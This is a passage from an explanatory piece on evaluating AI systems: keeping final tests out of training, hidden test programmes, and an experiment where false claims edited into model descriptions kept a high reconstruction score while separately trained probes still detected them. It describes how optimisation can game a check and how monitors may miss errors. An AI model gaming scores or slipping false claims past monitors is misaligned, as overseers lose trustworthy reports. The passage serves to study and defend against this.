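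That audit was useful because training had not optimised for it, which is why the final test should be kept out of training altogether. NIST (2026) has started a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on hidden data in a closed environment. But even a hidden test becomes less reliable if developers use its scores to choose between many versions, because they will partly select for luck. They need one set of items for choosing between versions and another for the final result.

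The two approaches can support each other. Dingeto used software to edit false claims into descriptions while keeping the reconstruction score high. The edits removed about 87% of the usual penalty for a false claim. When the model's own training had kept the relevant facts readable, separately fitted probes still distinguished the false claims with an AUC of 0.95. Without that training, the same kind of probe scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

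For the camera link, the company could include one detector's errors in the training loss, then run the final test with a different detector on new recordings. If both detectors were trained on similar photographs, they may miss the same people, so the guards should still check a sample of videos in which neither detector raised an alarm.
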